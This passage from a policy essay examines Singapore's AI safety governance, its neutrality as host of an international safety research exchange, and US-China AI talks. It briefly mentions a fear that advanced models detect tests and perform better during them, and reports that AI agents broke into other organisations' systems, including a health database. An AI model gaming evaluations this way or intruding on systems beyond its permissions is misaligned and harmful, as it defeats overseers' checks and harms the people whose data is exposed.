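By September, Teo was using aviation as a model for regulation. Lee (2026) reported in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* on a post in which she described the thousands of standards behind a safe flight and wrote, "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI". Days earlier, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had called on AI companies to slow down.

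The comparison has limits. Singapore can ground an airliner that lands there, and regulators in America and Europe certify new types of aircraft before they carry passengers. Singapore has no equivalent certificate to rely on for the most advanced AI models, and an open-weight model can run on a computer that no inspector will ever see. The sofa is even less like an AI system, because it can't detect a test and perform better during it, as Bengio and colleagues fear advanced models may.

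AI could probably copy incident reporting sooner than any other part of aviation safety. On 28 October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot of AI incident reporting at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), participating countries would agree on categories of incident and on what to share, then work out how to exchange the information securely. Wong wanted to include near misses that no existing rule requires anyone to report. The 2025 Consensus had already suggested sharing records of serious incidents. If the pilot goes ahead, it will be the most direct use so far of an idea from the Consensus, though Wong said his inspiration was aviation.

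### Law, guidance and plans

Members of Singapore's parliament have repeatedly asked whether the government will replace voluntary guidance with binding rules. In October 2025 MDDI (2025) replied that broad existing laws, such as the Personal Data Protection Act, covered many of the risks. In July 2026 MDDI (2026) gave a similar answer and added that the need for regulation depends on how people use a system, what harm it may do and whether existing measures work. When asked in August about mandatory requirements for high-consequence uses of agents, MDDI (2026) referred the questioner to its July reply.

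That reply sets two conditions for a new measure. Existing measures must be inadequate, and the government must be able to design "a suitable response". The second condition gives research a role in policy, because as long as nobody can test reliably whether a model is safe, the government can say that it has no suitable rule to impose. It could also use that reason to put off a decision for years.

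The tone changed in October, when Chee (2026), in *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach*, reported Teo's view that AI companies' safeguards against misuse are important but insufficient, since criminals can turn to open-weight models. She wanted stronger safeguards, and more human oversight where an AI system's actions could have a bigger impact. Four days later, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that Singapore was studying such measures. Elysia Tan (2026), in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, quoted Tan Kiat How telling Parliament that the government was reviewing how to strengthen its frameworks for agents. According to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026), the government was still working on safeguards and standards when his colleague Jasmin Lau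 answered questions in Parliament in November.

| Status in late 2026 | Measures |
|---|---|
| Law | Police powers against online scams, including those that use AI; a ban on manipulated content about election candidates; a duty on online services to remove harmful images after notice |
| Voluntary | The governance framework for AI agents of January 2026; AI Verify; transparency guidelines for chatbots; a guide to testing agents; accreditation of testing firms |
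| Under study | Stronger safeguards for high-risk uses; changes to existing frameworks to cover agents |
| Proposed to other countries | The incident-reporting pilot; a UN framework convention on AI safeguards |

The laws in the table apply to particular harms. None of them requires a developer to test an advanced model before releasing it.

The accreditation scheme Teo mentioned in her May speech has started. On 14 October IMDA named the first five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. As AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) explains, accreditation lasts a year and covers only the kinds of testing in which a firm has shown competence. The scheme should help companies that don't know which tester to trust, though no company has to hire one.

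Singapore has asked for much more abroad. In September it signed a declaration, led by Norway and Finland, that calls for binding international oversight of the most advanced models in place of self-regulation by companies. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reported that the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN it was too late to call for a halt, and suggested exploring a treaty like the one on climate change. The two positions are consistent, because an international law might bind developers in California or Hangzhou, over whom a national law would have little power. But Singapore would also give up little under binding rules on companies based elsewhere, so its signature is weaker evidence of its readiness to regulate than a law at home would be.

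### What the 2025 meeting caused

The first Exchange led directly to the second, which updated the first one's list and kept researchers from American and Chinese companies working on one document. There is much less evidence that the first Exchange changed policy. Singapore had published AI guidance since 2019 and launched AI Verify in 2022, and the accreditation scheme continues that work. The government's answers in Parliament hardly changed in the 15 months after the 2025 Consensus came out.

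The government's new urgency came after a summer in which AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' systems. The questions Teo and Tan Kiat How answered in October followed the news that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian health database. Those incidents explain the urgency much better than a research agenda from the year before. In September, Teo cited the Exchange and the Consensus as an example of international cooperation, not as the basis for any rule.

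The Consensus has probably had more influence on the officials who worked on it. IMDA staff helped to organise and write the 2026 edition, and people from three of the five accredited firms contributed to it. Five months after the second Exchange, IMDA published a guide to testing agents, in which it advises companies to examine what an agent does throughout a task and to keep monitoring it afterwards. The companion report's principles of auditability and runtime assurance are similar. IMDA credits the guide to other sources, including Singapore's AI safety institute and more than 20 companies, but its staff had spent three days in May discussing the same problems with people who build agents.

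## Can Singapore be a neutral host for AI safety research?

Chan Chun Sing, then education minister, made the clearest official claim that Singapore is neutral in AI in October 2024, six months before the first Exchange. He said he wanted people to see Singapore as "a trusted and neutral place" for collaboration. *Singapore aims to be a trusted, neutral hub for collaboration* (Chia, 2024) reports that he had challenged a local university to get the best American and Chinese AI models working side by side. Chan was talking about building and using AI, and he thought less sensitive uses, such as design, were a good place to build trust. Testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks is far more sensitive, so his remarks are limited evidence about safety research.

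Max Tegmark, who helped plan the Exchange, applied the idea to AI safety in May 2025, telling WIRED that Singapore gets along with both East and West and will not itself build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work).

Teo has passed up good opportunities to call Singapore neutral. At a conference in July 2025, an interviewer asked whether Singapore could still be a kind of "Switzerland of Asia", open to both American and Chinese companies. Teo (2025), in *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Fireside Chat at Fortune Brainstorm AI*, answered that Singapore acts in its own interests and that this "has to be our guiding principle". Earlier, the interviewer had described Singapore's attitude to the Chinese company DeepSeek as "more neutral" than America's. Teo put it differently, saying that companies weigh a model's performance, security and resilience,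 and that some may still be uneasy about DeepSeek.

In India in February 2026, Teo said Singapore wants to be a "trusted node", a place whose companies and people can use the most sophisticated technology because the technology's owners trust them not to misuse it. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the Fireside Chat on AI* (2026), she said that a country stays trusted by being consistent and principled, and that Singapore is "consistent in being pro-Singapore". Its choices sometimes match those of many countries and sometimes those of only a few.

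### Neutral, trusted or self-interested

A country is neutral if it takes no side in other countries' disputes, and trustworthy if it keeps its promises. It can keep its promises while openly taking sides. Britain, for example, is a trusted ally of the United States but is not neutral. A country can also act out of self-interest whether or not it is neutral or trustworthy.

Being a trusted node can make neutrality harder. Much of the technology Singapore wants is American, and the US government worries about China getting it. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A country that wants Washington to trust it with such chips may have to help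 keep Chinese customers from using them.

Teo gave 5G as an example of a principled choice. She said mobile operators choose equipment based on performance, security and resilience, within Singapore's rules. This is closer to neutrality than "pro-Singapore" sounds, because the government does not choose suppliers by nationality. But this approach only works while foreign governments let Singaporean companies buy from any supplier.

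Hosting scientific meetings requires much less than neutrality in every field. A host has to admit people from all sides, keep private discussions private and avoid slanting the meeting's text towards its own interests. Guests also need to be able to attend without their own governments treating it as disloyal. Britain met these conditions well enough in November 2023, when Chinese officials attended its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Self-interest can also help, because a host with an obvious reason to want safer AI is easier to trust than one whose reasons for paying for the meeting are unclear.

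### Reasons to choose Singapore

Singapore has working ties with both the United States and China, though they are uneven. In July 2025 Teo said that mapping Singapore's AI risk framework to the American one also gave Singapore a basis for working with other countries, particularly those in the network of AI safety institutes. With China, she was interested in how its industries apply AI. Singapore's official cooperation on safety has therefore been closer with the United States, and the Exchange matters more for ties with China because it includes Chinese safety researchers who are largely absent from the government dialogue.

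Singapore also has no frontier developer of its own to protect when its officials chair discussions about the failures of OpenAI or Alibaba. Its government-backed language model, SEA-LION, is for Southeast Asian languages, and Teo admitted that it is not the biggest. Nearly every other country lacks a frontier developer too, but fewer have an AI safety institute and a government willing to organise such a meeting twice. Singapore also buys most of its advanced AI from abroad, so it has a stake in other people's safety work, which Teo explained by comparing AI with aircraft.

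Singapore convenes the Forum of Small States at the United Nations. The Forum dates from 1992 and has 108 members, more than half of the UN's 193. In recent years Singapore has extended this work to digital issues, and it produced an AI Playbook for Small States with Rwanda. In *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the United Nations Office* (2026), Teo argued that all countries, including those with little AI research of their own, should be able to engage with technical evidence on AI.

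This record shows that Singapore can organise and that many governments are comfortable with it chairing. It is weaker evidence that Singapore can bring rivals together, since small states often want similar things from large ones. The Forum could be more useful for widening the Exchange. Contributors to the 2026 Consensus came from only 13 countries, and the other members of the Forum will mostly have to live with AI they neither built nor tested.

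The best argument for Singapore is that researchers from both powers came in 2025 and again in 2026, even though by then both powers had reason to know that Singapore was not strictly neutral, or that its neutrality offered limited protection.

### The Manus case

Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025 to avoid scrutiny from Western regulators and to raise money more easily. In December it agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion, but in April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the companies to undo the sale. Ang (2026) explains in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* that Manus's legal status as a Singaporean company made no difference, because it still had a presence in China.

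Meta has kept Manus and its staff out of Meta's internal data systems since the start of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August, CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) reported that the deal was off.

The Singapore government did not comment publicly until July, when Chee Hong Tat, the national development minister, said that China had not violated Singaporean law and that Singapore respects the security concerns of both China and the United States. China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026) also reports his view that a technology company's home government decides whether the company may relocate to Singapore. This position is even-handed, but it is also an admission that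 Singapore cannot protect a company from its home government.

The case is mainly about business. Scientists who fly in for a short meeting do not transfer ownership of anything, and the second Exchange went ahead a month after Beijing's order with Chinese companies taking part. But governments can also stop people from travelling. Gunja Gargeshwari, an executive at the data company Bright Data, told Ang that researchers at some of its Chinese customers cannot leave China without telling the government. If Beijing started refusing permission, the Exchange could quickly lose its Chinese guests. Singapore would have little basis for objecting if it applied Chee Hong Tat's reasoning about companies.

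### The American ban on foreign users

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its top models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and turned both models off worldwide (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, 2026). Some early testers, including Cisco, kept access to a preview version of Mythos, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026).

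About two weeks after the ban began, Washington let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Washington had lifted the restrictions altogether by 1 July.

The order covered all foreigners, so it is not evidence of what Washington thinks of Singapore in particular. But it is a problem for Teo's argument about a trusted node, which depends on a country being able to earn access through years of good conduct. ENISA lost access even though its job is to defend computer systems and it works for a group of countries that are mostly American allies. Washington made its first exceptions for American firms.

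This matters more for safety research than the Manus case does. Researchers can meet and agree on a list of problems without running a model, but they cannot jointly test one that half of them may not use. Singapore's safety institute takes part in international testing, and a longer ban could have left it unable to examine the models that most need it. If the Exchange moves from writing lists to running joint experiments, it will depend more on decisions made in Washington. The ban lasted only weeks, but it could happen again. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* notes that the US government now has a process, voluntary in name only, for reviewing models before release.

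### Investors and international groupings

Singapore wants AI companies to invest, and both American and Chinese companies have done so. OpenAI committed S$300 million in May 2026, the month of the second Exchange, and announced its first applied AI lab outside the United States. Google DeepMind has also opened a lab in Singapore, and the Chinese company Tencent has expanded there. Because the money comes from both the United States and China, it probably does little to make Singapore favour either country.

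AI companies' investment in Singapore could tilt the host towards them. If participants wanted to publish a comparison of how well each developer's safeguards hold up, the government would be organising a meeting that embarrassed some of its own investors. This is a real concern for a scientific host, and would remain one even if China and the United States were on good terms. It has mattered little so far because a list of research priorities does not rank companies. If the Exchange took on work that did compare them, a planning committee that could publish without the government's approval would help.

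The international groupings Singapore joins lean towards the United States. In December 2025 it signed the Pax Silica Declaration, which came out of an American-led summit in Washington on AI and related industries. According to MDDI (2025), the other signatories were Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and the United States. The declaration is not binding and refers to prosperity, technological progress and economic security. MDDI (2026) told Parliament in January that the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates also took part in the summit, but they are not on the ministry's list of signatories, so Singapore could presumably have attended without signing. The ministry said that Singapore took part for mutual benefit, and that advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure are key industries for the country.

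China has its own grouping, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set it up. The founding members include Russia, Pakistan and two of Singapore's ASEAN neighbours, Indonesia and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Singapore has been invited, and in September MDDI (2026) told Parliament that the government would consider the invitation alongside its other dealings with China, and that it was "less meaningful to make one-to-one comparisons" between such initiatives.

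The ministry has a point, since joining a new international organisation involves different commitments from signing a non-binding declaration. But a strictly neutral country would have joined both or neither, and by September Singapore had joined only the American one. This does not seem to have hurt the Exchange. Singapore signed the declaration five months before the second meeting, and the Chinese companies still came. WAICO may matter more in the long run. Its founding agreement lists making AI safe as an aim, and Beijing may come to prefer that Chinese researchers do their international safety work in Shanghai.

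### Washington and Beijing talk directly

While researchers met in Singapore, the US and Chinese governments began to discuss AI. President Trump and President Xi met three times between May and November 2026. Their economic officials, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, met just before the September summit.

| Date and place | Who met | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | Trump and Xi | They discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it |
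| 20 September, New York | Bessent and He | They agreed to keep talking; the US proposed alerts about AI incidents that could threaten national security |
| Late September, Washington | Trump and Xi | They agreed to set up an AI safety channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" |
| 19 November, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | By the American account, they agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI |

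The name of the dialogue comes from the Trump administration, which calls all AI "super intelligence". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. It also said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Two months later, Chinese state media were still writing "artificial intelligence".

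The two sides also described the Shenzhen meeting differently. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". These commitments differ, because many military decisions are not major. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The statement is welcome, but nobody can yet check whether either army is keeping to it.

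Singapore does not appear to have taken part in these talks. Every meeting took place in China or the United States. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) expected the next one at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Her newspaper, Singapore's *Straits Times*, covered the September and November meetings without mentioning a Singaporean role, though it would have had good reason to report one.

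Singapore has hosted difficult summits before, including Trump's meeting with Kim Jong Un in 2018. But leaders who are happy to visit each other do not need a third country. Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which Ng says Xi had not done for any foreign leader since taking power. The case for a neutral venue would be stronger if relations got worse, but the two governments might then stop their researchers from going.

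### What researchers can add

The Exchange could help most with the American proposal for alerts. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says that such a system would benefit from contact points, emergency procedures and an agreed way to classify incidents. Researchers can do much of the work on classification. Bucknall and colleagues thought a common definition of an AI incident was among the things rivals could agree on fairly easily.

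There is no sign, however, that the proposal came from Singapore. Neither government seems to have credited the Exchange, and governments set up hotlines long before AI was a concern. The summer's break-ins by AI agents are a likelier reason for the sudden interest.

The Exchange is probably more useful as a complement to the talks than as preparation for them. Lim and Kok note that the proposed alert system leaves out the private sector, although AI companies will often be the first to know of an incident. The Exchange does include people from American and Chinese companies, but no US government agency seems to have contributed to either edition of the Consensus. Even an idea that everyone in Singapore supports therefore has no obvious way of reaching Bessent.

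Researchers can also keep talking when officials stop. The German Marshall Fund's article describes recent engagement between the US and China as mostly frustrating, and a group that meets every year to discuss technical problems could preserve some contact during the next dispute. It could not replace an official channel, because agreeing on technical matters, such as how to define an incident, does not ensure that officials will answer each other's calls. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

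Even contact between researchers is becoming less certain. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the output of American ones. China called the accusation groundless. Two months earlier, the 2026 Consensus had listed people from Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic as contributors. An American company's lawyers may well object to its staff discussing tests of dangerous abilities with Alibaba's staff at a third Exchange, and Singapore could do little to reassure the lawyers.
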